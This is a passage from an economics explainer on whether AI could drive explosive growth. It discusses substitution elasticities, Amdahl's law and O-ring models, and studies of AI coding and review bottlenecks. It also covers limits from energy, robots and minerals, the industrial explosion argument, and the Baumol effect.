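The estimates so far compare machines or software with other inputs. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, tried to estimate σ between work people can do remotely and work they can't, which is close to the division between cognitive and physical labour. He used a language model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them as possible to do remotely.

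Barnett's main evidence for a high σ is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers moved to remote work in early 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall could reflect the millions who stopped working. He argues that a low σ would have caused a much deeper slump. He estimated σ = 12.9 by fitting a CES function to US data since 2008, but warns readers not to take the figure literally.

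He then considers values of σ from 0.5 to 10, taking the low value from studies of food and other goods. In his scenarios, the supply of remote work grows 100 to 1,000 times, and half of the displaced workers move to other tasks. Output roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and rises more than tenfold at σ = 10. Spread over a decade, those gains would mean growth of about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% a year in the second.

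The shift to remote work during the pandemic is weak evidence that cognitive work can replace physical work, because people who moved home kept doing the same tasks. If a lawyer can draft contracts at home, the task doesn't require an office, but that isn't evidence that more contracts can make up for fewer haircuts or less building work. The jobs that moved were also those best suited to remote work, and government support propped up spending while they moved.

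Barnett accepts that the share of remote tasks may simply be larger than people thought, but says that automating them would have a very large effect either way. That is true, but the two readings imply very different increases in output. If 60% of tasks were remote, σ were 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moved to non-remote tasks, output could grow by a factor of at most about 4.4. With Barnett's 34% and σ = 10, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output by a factor of about 300.

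He also cites research on skilled and unskilled workers, which mostly puts σ between 1 and 3, and perhaps near 4 after correcting for publication bias. But when graduates are plentiful, some of them take jobs that other workers used to do, such as stacking shelves, and this raises the measured σ. An AI system without a robot body can't move into physical work like that.

### From small changes to a thousandfold increase

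Even a perfect estimate of today's σ might not hold after a thousandfold increase in the abundant input. Suppose a school system can teach equally well by video or in a classroom. A video lesson takes 54 minutes of remote work and 6 minutes of in-person work, and a classroom lesson takes the reverse. With 1,000 hours of each kind of work, the system can give 2,000 lessons.

If remote hours double, the schools move pupils to video and give 3,000 lessons. Adding more remote hours can raise the total only to 10,000, because by then every lesson is on video and each one still needs six minutes of somebody's time in person. Measured σ is therefore infinite at first and then drops to zero. An economist who saw only the doubling would conclude that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, and would expect a thousandfold increase in remote hours to produce about a million lessons.

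Past data can also understate how well analysts can replace the laboratory. Take the drug company at σ = 0.5, and suppose a team of analysts could instead produce 10 findings a year by simulation alone. With one or two teams, the company would ignore this method, because another team adds more by helping the laboratory. An estimate from those years would give a σ of exactly 0.5 and imply a ceiling of 200 findings a year. With 100 teams, the company would use both methods and produce 1,120 findings a year, and each further team would add 10 more.

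The two cases differ in whether any method of production can do without the scarce input entirely. Small changes can't show whether such a method exists, because nobody would use one until the scarce input became expensive enough. The objection to extrapolation therefore applies to both Barnett's 300-fold increase and the 19% gain at σ = 0.3.

The available data cover a narrow range of price changes. In the later part of the sample that Bontadini and colleagues use, the measured price of computers, communications equipment and software fell by only 0.6% a year. When they simulate a fall of 10% a year, the cost share of these inputs reaches zero within 30 years. With a constant σ between 0 and 1, the share would shrink but never disappear. Their equation and the constant-σ equation would fit small price changes about equally well, so the difference comes from the choice of equation.

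Computers are again the best check, because they did become more abundant by many orders of magnitude. Over that range, the fall in their income share fits a σ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, if new uses count as part of substitution. This estimate is well above 0.3 but does not support values such as 10. It also comes from a single technology that had decades to spread.

### Short-run and long-run σ

In Oberfield and Raval's estimates, σ rises over time as more things can adjust. The last column of the table shows the highest output, as a multiple of today's, that unlimited cognitive labour could produce if its cost share were one third and the same σ applied to it.

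| What can adjust | σ | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| A plant's own machines and workforce, within about five years | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| A plant's own machines and workforce, in the long run | 0.34 | 1.23 |
| All of manufacturing, as customers also switch between plants | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| Technology as well | between the sector's σ and 1 | 1.5 or more |

The last row comes from theory. When labour becomes expensive, inventors have more reason to look for ways to use less of it. In Oberfield and Raval's model, their inventions can move σ from below 1 closer to 1, but never past it. A different model of invention could allow σ to exceed 1.

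AI may become abundant faster than factories, offices and hospitals can reorganise, and the low values would then apply first. An 11% gain over five years would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth. A 2.6-fold gain over twenty years would add almost 5 points a year, before counting any growth in machines, energy and the other inputs that AI doesn't replace.

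## How one slow step limits a chain of work

A single σ for the whole economy sums up a vast number of separate workflows, and the limit is easier to see inside one of them. A software project might need 100 hours of work, with 60 for writing code and 40 for planning, reviewing and releasing it. If AI makes the writing 20 times faster, the 60 hours shrink to 3 and the project takes 43 hours, which is about 2.3 times faster overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times faster.

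### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the steps that speed up, and let k be how many times faster they get. If the original time is 1, then:

1. The unchanged steps still take 1 − p.
2. The faster steps now take p/k.
3. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, or 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

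As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 when p is 0.6.

Once k is large, raising p helps far more than raising k. If AI also did half of the other 40 hours' work 20 times faster, the project would take 24 hours and the speed-up would be 4.2. Faster coding alone could not achieve that. If AI-written code instead needed ten extra hours of review, the project would take 53 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.9.

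The law gives the time one project takes, but the number of projects a firm finishes also depends on whether the people who wrote code can do the other work. If they can, the firm finishes 2.3 times as many projects as before. If the planners and reviewers are separate staff who were already fully busy, each project takes less time, but the firm finishes no more projects than before.

Amdahl's ceiling, 1/(1 − s), has the same form as the earlier gain from infinitely productive tasks at σ = 0.5. The match is a coincidence, since the two calculations make opposite assumptions. Amdahl's law assumes that no step can replace another (σ = 0), but that the saved hours move freely to the remaining steps. The σ = 0.5 calculation assumes that tasks can partly replace each other, but that workers stay on their original tasks.

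### When the qualities of the steps multiply

Amdahl's law deals with slow steps, but a step done badly can also hold back a project. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal, or O-ring, failed in one of its booster rockets. Michael Kremer named his 1993 model of production after the seal. In the model, each step has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the product's value that survives that step, and the model multiplies these qualities together.

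Suppose a product with five steps is worth $1,000 if everyone does everything perfectly.

| Quality of the first four steps | Last step at 0.9 | Last step at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | $590 | $197 |
| Perfect | $900 | $300 |
| Gain from perfecting them | $310 | $103 |

Lowering the last step's quality from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the gain from perfecting the other four by two thirds. It also caps the product's value at $300, because the other steps' qualities cannot exceed 1. Improving the last step becomes more valuable as the others improve. Raising its quality from 0.3 to 0.9 adds $394 when the others are at 0.9 and $600 when they are perfect.

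Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a worker has 40 hours for five steps, and the quality of each step is a tenth of the hours spent on it, up to a maximum of 1. With eight hours each, every step has a quality of 0.8, and the product keeps 33% (0.8⁵) of its full value. If a machine takes over one step at the same quality, the worker can spend ten hours on each of the other four, and the product keeps 80%. Even a machine with a quality of 0.5 would raise the product's value from 33% to 50%, although it does the step worse than the worker did.

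Real work rarely improves in such a straight line with time, so the example overstates the benefit of automation. But it shows why the value of automating a task depends on the other tasks too. In this example, a second machine would save hours without improving the product, since the remaining tasks are already done perfectly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, and that workers' income can rise while they still do the bottleneck tasks.

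Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. By Amdahl's law, those workers could produce up to ten times as much. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that how much they actually produce depends on demand. Lawyers freed from reviewing documents might give better advice to more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

### Chains of AI steps with one human check

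A worker using AI need not spend time checking every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who hands AI several consecutive steps and checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. One of the paper's examples has three steps, with times given here in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
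|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the worker considers each step separately, the first two are quicker by hand. Only the last is worth giving to AI, at an average of 4/0.9 = 4.4 minutes, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, so the worker needs 3.9 attempts on average. Each takes four minutes to check, for a total of 15.6 minutes. AI does the middle step badly, but giving it that step saves time overall because the worker can skip the slow check of the first step.

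This result depends on a four-minute check of the final output being enough to reveal a mistake in any step. If the check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would be slower than the step-by-step arrangement. The model also treats each attempt as independent, but an AI system that misunderstands a request may well do so again.

Chaining steps together makes the gains from better AI arrive in jumps. Suppose two neighbouring steps each take 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check. If AI succeeds at each step 50% or 60% of the time, the worker is faster doing both by hand, which takes 16 minutes. At 70%, having AI do both steps before the worker checks the result takes 12.2 minutes, and at 90% it takes 7.4. But if a step that AI usually fails sits between the two, the worker still does everything by hand at 70%. Two jobs with the same number of AI-suitable steps can therefore gain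 very different amounts.

Data on AI use fit this picture. Across documented business processes and occupations, Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI cluster together more than they would by chance, and that people are more likely to give AI the same kind of step when they also give it the neighbouring steps. For the occupations, a language model supplied the order of the steps, which largely matched records of real work.

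### A company that doubled its code changes

A bottleneck should show up first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

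The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to around 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026 and may or may not be due to AI, so the true effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

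Review became the limiting step. The company had more developers and each produced more, so it produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with such comments therefore grew roughly 1.7 times, barely faster than the number of reviewers. If the company had kept to its old standard of review, its code output might also have grown about 1.7 times instead of tripling.

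More of the work bypassed the bottleneck, which was careful human review. AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end. Changes that still went through careful human review did not get faster. The slowest tenth of them had taken at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, and took at least 73 hours in 2026.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examine later steps in the chain. They study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code under the developer's supervision.

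| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

Adding the two columns and the commits that autonomous agents make on their own gives the paper's main result: coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly uneven because autonomous agents add to the coding figure but cannot publish releases themselves. The gap is just as clear for interactive agents alone, with coding activity up 109% and releases up 20%.

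Any tendency for people to adopt tools when they are about to be busy probably explains little of the effect. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features showed a brief burst of activity but no lasting rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang fit a CES function to the autocomplete column, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit has σ = 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for tasks across the economy. With the fitted values, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the gain shrinks at each of the five later stages. Autocomplete had already delivered nearly all of that. Interactive agents raised releases by twice as much, probably because they also help with files, commits and pull requests, which fits Amdahl's point that the steps left unimproved limit the overall gain.

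I would not put much weight on 0.25 itself. It comes from fitting two parameters to five numbers, and it assumes that developers don't shift their effort towards the later stages, which they surely do. Counting releases can also miss increases in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month will show no increase even if each version contains twice as many features.

### Review, quality or demand

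Human review explains only part of the gap between code and finished software. The evidence for review's role is strongest at the company He and colleagues studied, where they could see the queue. The GitHub data show gains fading at the later stages, but not what people were doing at those stages. AI can also add to reviewers' workload. Scientific American reports that low-quality AI submissions are taking up core developers' time in some open-source projects.

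In app stores, by contrast, more programs got through every stage of production. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new programs in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

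Either the extra apps are worse or people have limited attention for new ones, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang say their data can't separate the two explanations. Both are probably true. Easier coding makes it worthwhile to publish weaker ideas, and users have to find a good app among twice as many rivals. Software that people write for themselves or their own firm doesn't have to compete for attention in this way, but the study doesn't cover it.

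On code quality, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid. That rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but security flaws and hard-to-maintain code can take years to cause trouble.

### Reorganising around the bottleneck

Firms can respond to a bottleneck by reorganising the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which a firm gives AI some steps of existing jobs, from a long run, in which it also changes which steps each job includes. Gans gives the example of a hospital that starts using AI to read scans. Its radiologists could spend their time advising other doctors and supervising the system, or the hospital could split those duties between two specialists. In the software example, the firm would finish 2.3 times as many projects if it moved programmers into planning and review, but no more than before if it kept them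 in their old jobs.

Firms can also hand the checking to AI, as the software company did for most of its changes. How much this helps depends on whether AI reviewers catch the problems that people catch. The best direct comparisons come from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI to be correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that human reviewers did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference, where 53.9% of respondents found the reviews useful and 49.4% said they missed points a human would probably have caught.

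AI reviewers also repeated each other far more than human reviewers did. In the first study, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for pairs of humans. A second check helps most when it catches errors the first one misses. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors let only 4% through if their misses are independent, but the full 20% if they miss the same ones. AI can therefore take over much of the checking before it can safely replace the last human check, and a firm that removes that check early accepts more risk in return for speed.

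In software, the reorganisation has been fast. AI review overtook human review within months of the company's target, whereas rearranging factories around electric motors took decades. The GitHub study suggests that better models are speeding up the reorganisation. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the gain in commits levelled off for months, then rose sharply when a stronger model came out in November 2025.

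But the company was an unusually easy case, with no limit on AI spending and a boss who had staked his target on the result. Even there, the gain depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. Much of the world's important software is older than that, and in the company's older repositories the estimated gain was only 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

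Every step in these examples is cognitive labour, so better models could in principle ease each bottleneck in turn. The drug company's chain of work also includes experiments, which still have to wait for cells to grow.

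## Physical inputs: machines, energy and manual work

The drug company could avoid some of that waiting by growing more cultures at once, but it would then need more incubators, floor space and electricity, and more people to handle the samples. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model this problem for a whole economy.

### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

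The intelligence sector in the model covers work that nobody has to be present to do, and the physical sector covers everything else. Surgeons and classroom teachers belong to the physical sector, however much thinking they do. Three CES functions then give total output:

1. Physical output, P, combines ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, with labour (σ = 0.6).
2. Intelligence output, I, combines AI capital with labour. AI does some of the intelligence tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks replace one another fairly easily (σ = 2.2).
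3. Total output combines P and I, again with σ = 0.6.

Kording and Marinescu take the 0.6 in step 3 from the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in manufacturing. They assume that workers move freely between the two sectors until both pay the same wage.

The returns to intelligence level off mainly because of step 3. With P fixed, more AI raises I without limit, but output approaches a ceiling that depends on P, as in the earlier CES examples. Better thinking can reduce the time and material a machine wastes, but it can't raise output further once there is no waste left. Step 2 also reduces the returns, though by less, because doubling all the inputs to the intelligence sector raises its output by only 92%.

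### Why wages can rise and then fall

When AI takes over intelligence tasks, the displaced workers move into physical work, where more people must share the existing machines, as in the earlier example. But abundant intelligence also makes each worker more productive, so wages can rise or fall. The table shows output and wages as multiples of their levels before any automation, calculated from the model's equations and baseline values with both kinds of capital fixed.

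| Intelligence tasks done by AI | Workers in physical sector | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 53% | 3.4 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 |
| 100%, with unlimited AI capital | 100% | 18.4 | 7.4 |

The wage rises by about a third, then falls back to only 7% above its starting level, even though output grows almost sixfold. This rise and fall is a possibility more than a forecast, because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate it. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. The baseline also fits today's economy poorly. Kording and Marinescu estimate that machines had taken over about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018, and somewhat more since. When machines do 20% of these tasks, the model puts over half the workforce in physical jobs,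 but only about 30% of US workers in the survey they use need their feet or legs for their job.

Doubling the stock of physical capital raises the peak wage and makes the early rise steeper. The fixed-capital results therefore apply mainly to a sudden change, before investors have built more machines.

### When AI capital keeps doubling

In a second set of runs, AI takes over every intelligence task within five years while AI capital grows. If AI capital doubles every 6 months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but never fall, since the extra AI makes up for the crowding.

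The third run keeps the 24-month doubling but makes the two sectors substitutes, with σ = 1.33. Wages now fall before automation is complete, because AI competes with the physical work people have moved into. Afterwards, wages grow without limit. A high σ therefore hurts workers during the transition but helps them later, provided physical work still needs people.

Kording and Marinescu conclude that saturation rules out a singularity, meaning runaway growth driven by intelligence alone. But the ceiling in their baseline is very high. In the 6-month run, AI capital grows about a thousandfold in five years. By the model's equations, output is then 18 times its starting level and at 98% of the ceiling, so it grows by nearly 80% a year for five years and then almost stops growing. Much of the gain comes from putting idle AI capital to work at the start, and from the illustrative weights. Starting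 from 20% automation, the ceiling is 5.3 times current output. Growth beyond the ceiling depends on how fast people or machines can expand the physical sector.

### How fast physical inputs grow now

At their recent rates, several physical inputs take far longer to double than the 2.6 years or so that 30% growth allows.

| Input | Time to double |
|---|---|
| World electricity use | 24 years |
| US capital, including machines and buildings | 24 years |
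| Robotic arms made each year | 8 years |
| Electricity use by data centres | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots made each year | 10 months |
| Humanoid robots made each year | 6 months |
| Computing power used for leading AI models | 6 months |

Most inputs that double quickly start from a tiny base. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If their use keeps growing 15% a year while all other use grows 3%, they will still account for only about 5% of the total in 2034. Fast growth in data centres is therefore weak evidence that total electricity use can grow fast.

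The power industry is slow to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit it sells. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) simulates an economy with AI that can do all human work. Electricity generation in the simulation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Even the first doubling requires growth of 19% a year.

Chips are harder to judge. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites the six-month doubling of computing power, but AI companies can achieve part of that by outbidding other buyers for existing chips. Eventually they need new chip factories, which take a long time to build and require very specialised equipment. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's technical series, suggested that advanced chips might be the main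 bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but added that he had not studied the question in detail. Even with a small share of spending, chips could limit growth if nobody can speed up production of a machine that every chip factory needs.

Construction times vary widely between countries. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Similar Western projects usually take at least two years. Converting an existing US car plant takes six to ten months.

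Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. The scarcest components are reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current output of reducers would support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used them. If robots become good enough by the end of 2027 for demand to be practically unlimited, Denain and Rivière consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

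If each humanoid worked around the clock and replaced four people, ten million would do the work of 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would still be scarce in 2030 on this schedule. The estimate assumes people run the factories and leaves out robots that help build more robots.

### Minerals, sunlight and land

Investment can expand all the inputs in the table, though some only slowly. Minerals are partly fixed, since nobody can make more copper, but higher prices make poorer ores worth mining. Known copper reserves of 980 million tonnes would be enough for about 180 terawatts of solar capacity at the 5.5 tonnes per megawatt that today's solar plants use. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, though panels reach their full capacity only in strong sunlight.

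Thinking can also help by finding ways to use less copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* sketches a solar power system that needs about 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt. The system would last only one year and relies on cells that nobody yet makes at scale, so it is better evidence of what is physically possible than of what anyone could build soon. Oil would limit growth sooner than copper. Binder estimates that building a capital stock four times today's would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, which would push the economy towards solar and nuclear power.

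The sunlight that reaches Earth is fixed at about 8,600 times current human energy use. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach this limit after about 300 years at 3% annual growth, 35 years at 30%, or 13 years if it doubled every year. Fixed limits like this therefore rule out centuries of explosive growth, but not a few decades of it.

Waste heat would cause trouble sooner. Energy from fossil fuels or nuclear reactors adds heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface, and a hundredfold rise in its use would directly warm the planet by about 1°C. At 30% annual growth, energy use would rise that much in less than 18 years. Solar power largely avoids this problem but needs space. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the sunlight falling on 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's energy, but panels would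 have to convert more than half of that sunlight into usable energy. Good panels now convert 22%, so they would have to cover at least 5% of the oceans.

### The industrial explosion

Kording and Marinescu's ceiling depends on P being fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI would help raise P by designing better robots, planning factories and directing the people who build them. Robots could later do the construction too. Growiec and colleagues also expect physical capital, including chips and robots, to be the main bottleneck once AI can do all the thinking. But investment can increase physical capital, so they expect output to keep growing with it.

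Today, if a country doubled its machines without adding workers, many of the machines would sit idle. In the United States, people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, leaving little to add new machines. If robots could run factories, mines and building sites, additional machines would produce more output, which could be used to build still more machines. Supporters of this argument call the result an industrial explosion.

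To see what determines how fast an automated complex grows, suppose it has 100 machines, makes 70 new ones a year and loses 10 to wear.

- If it keeps all the new machines, the stock grows 60% a year and doubles in about 18 months.
- If it sells half of them to consumers, the stock grows 25% a year and doubles in just over three years.
- If it keeps them all but each takes an extra year to install, the stock grows 40% a year and doubles in about two years.

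Sustained growth of 30% a year requires the stock of robots and factories to double at least every 2.6 years, after accounting for consumption, wear and delays. The second case falls just short of that rate.

### Evidence on the doubling time

Binder estimates the real figure from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and from data on the equipment each one uses. In his model, he replaces the workers with robots and computers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

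| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| All output reinvested, but robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run their current hours | just over 2 years |
| All output reinvested, with production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Energy is the most important constraint in these calculations. If solar panels supplied all the electricity, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, compared with 19 days for iron and steel. The whole economy would then double in about 17 months, instead of 7 with fossil fuels.

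All these figures are well below 2.6 years, but they describe an economy that already specialises in making machines. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch at once, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. He also measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, so doubling steel and machinery need not double GDP.

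Industry-wide averages could also hide a slow step. The tables show how much equipment chipmakers hold, but not whether the only supplier of a vital tool could double its output in a year. They are therefore better evidence that no large industry is too slow than that no small one is.

Supporters also point to how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A $30,000 robot that did $30 of work an hour, day and night, would earn back its price in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a more cautious price of $100,000 and still get a payback time of less than six months. Both calculations assume today's wages, which would fall for any job that millions of robots could do. A quick payback explains why investors would rush to buy the first robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast mines and power stations could expand to supply millions more.

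Wartime production shows how fast output of a single product can grow. According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the demand shock of the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry, even with vast government funding. But these industries took workers, metal and factories from the rest of the economy, and an economy cannot do that when all of it has to grow at once.

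### Whether hands stay expensive

Binder's calculation assumes that robots can do all the physical work, the assumption critics have most reason to doubt. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that logic is easy to automate, while the perception and movement that people manage without effort are hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to a growth model in which computers eventually do all essential work.

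In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate as cognitive work. With computing power growing 22% a year, machines take over cognitive tasks after 11.5 years and physical tasks after 92 years. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep that half permanently, because the model fixes physical work's share of spending at half.

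The 92-year estimate depends heavily on its inputs. The ranges Bara cites allow a gap from a hundredfold to ten-millionfold, and his example uses the largest. A hundredfold gap would bring the date forward to year 35. If computing power doubled every year, even the largest gap would close in 27 years. The model also treats dexterity as depending only on computing power, when it may depend just as much on better hands and sensors or more practice.

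Binder argues that robots have mainly lacked a mind to control them, rather than adequate hardware, and that AI can now supply one. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. But as Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. If mechanical hands were nearly as good as human ones, companies in rich countries would have had a strong reason to hire cheap remote operators abroad. They rarely did, which suggests that the hands, the sensors or the connection were also a problem.

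Robots in 2026 give some support to both sides. In April, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could do little useful work, and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. By August, Binder could cite robots that folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and a child-sized humanoid on sale for about $13,500. Moravec's observation implies that tasks like folding laundry should be hard for robots. But folding laundry is still much easier than rewiring an old house, where every wall is different and a mistake can start a fire.

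Very fast growth may not require robots to do every task. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that they could all learn the remaining task and would move to where it was needed. At 30% a year, 20-fold growth takes about 11 years. If people had to keep a quarter of the tasks, production could only quadruple before labour ran short, which would take just over five years at the same rate.

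## Why spending moves to the goods that stay expensive

Robots and AI would raise output more in some industries than in others. If they made cars 20 times as plentiful but haircuts only twice as plentiful, few people would want 20 cars, so people would spend much of their money on haircuts and other things that stayed scarce. Some economists consider this shift, called the Baumol effect, the strongest reason to doubt that AI could cause explosive GDP growth.

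### Thirty years of uneven progress

Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it barely changes. Manufacturing belongs to the first group because people buying an air conditioner don't care how much labour went into it. In the second group, the labour is "itself the end product". For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it.

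Suppose an economy makes only software and home care, with labour as the only input. People initially spend half their money on each. Productivity grows 20% a year in software and 1% in care, and workers can change jobs, so both sectors pay the same wage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and here it is between the two goods people buy rather than between inputs.

1. After 30 years, an hour of work produces 237 times as much software (1.2³⁰) and 1.35 times as much care (1.01³⁰).
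2. Prices follow labour costs, so the price of care relative to software is 176 times what it was.
3. The ratio of care spending to software spending rises by a factor of 176^(1−σ), or 13.3. Software's share of spending falls to 1/(1 + 13.3), which is 7%.
4. Total output grows at roughly the average of the two productivity growth rates, weighted by spending: 7% × 20% + 93% × 1% = 2.3%.

| Year | Price of care relative to software | Software's share of spending | Growth of total output |
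|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 30% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 31 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 176 | 7% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5,533 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Growth falls towards the slow sector's 1%. Baumol's own version keeps the two outputs in a fixed ratio (σ = 0), and growth would already be down to 1.1% in year 30. At σ = 2, people instead buy so much more software as it gets cheaper that its share of spending passes 99%, and growth approaches 20%.

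Care becomes more expensive only relative to other goods. If wages stayed at $20 an hour, the price of the care that an hour's work initially provided would fall from $20 to about $15, while the price of the software that an hour's work initially produced would fall from $20 to 8 cents.

Sectors with slow productivity growth don't always take a growing share of spending. Baumol expected people to keep paying for education and retailing, but he thought theatres and fine restaurants might shrink into luxuries, be left to amateurs or depend on donations.

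### Limits on demand and limits on production

The software sector in this example could make 237 times as much as before with half the workforce, but its output rises only 33-fold because people would rather have more care, and workers move to provide it. Software output is held back because consumers don't want much more of it, not because of a bottleneck like the laboratory that limited the drug company's findings.

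Automating a whole sector can therefore reduce its share of GDP to zero. If AI made software free in year 30, software's share would fall to zero, and total output would rise by another 16% once the last programmers had moved into care. Farming has already fallen from about half of US output to a percent or two, even though farms now grow far more food.

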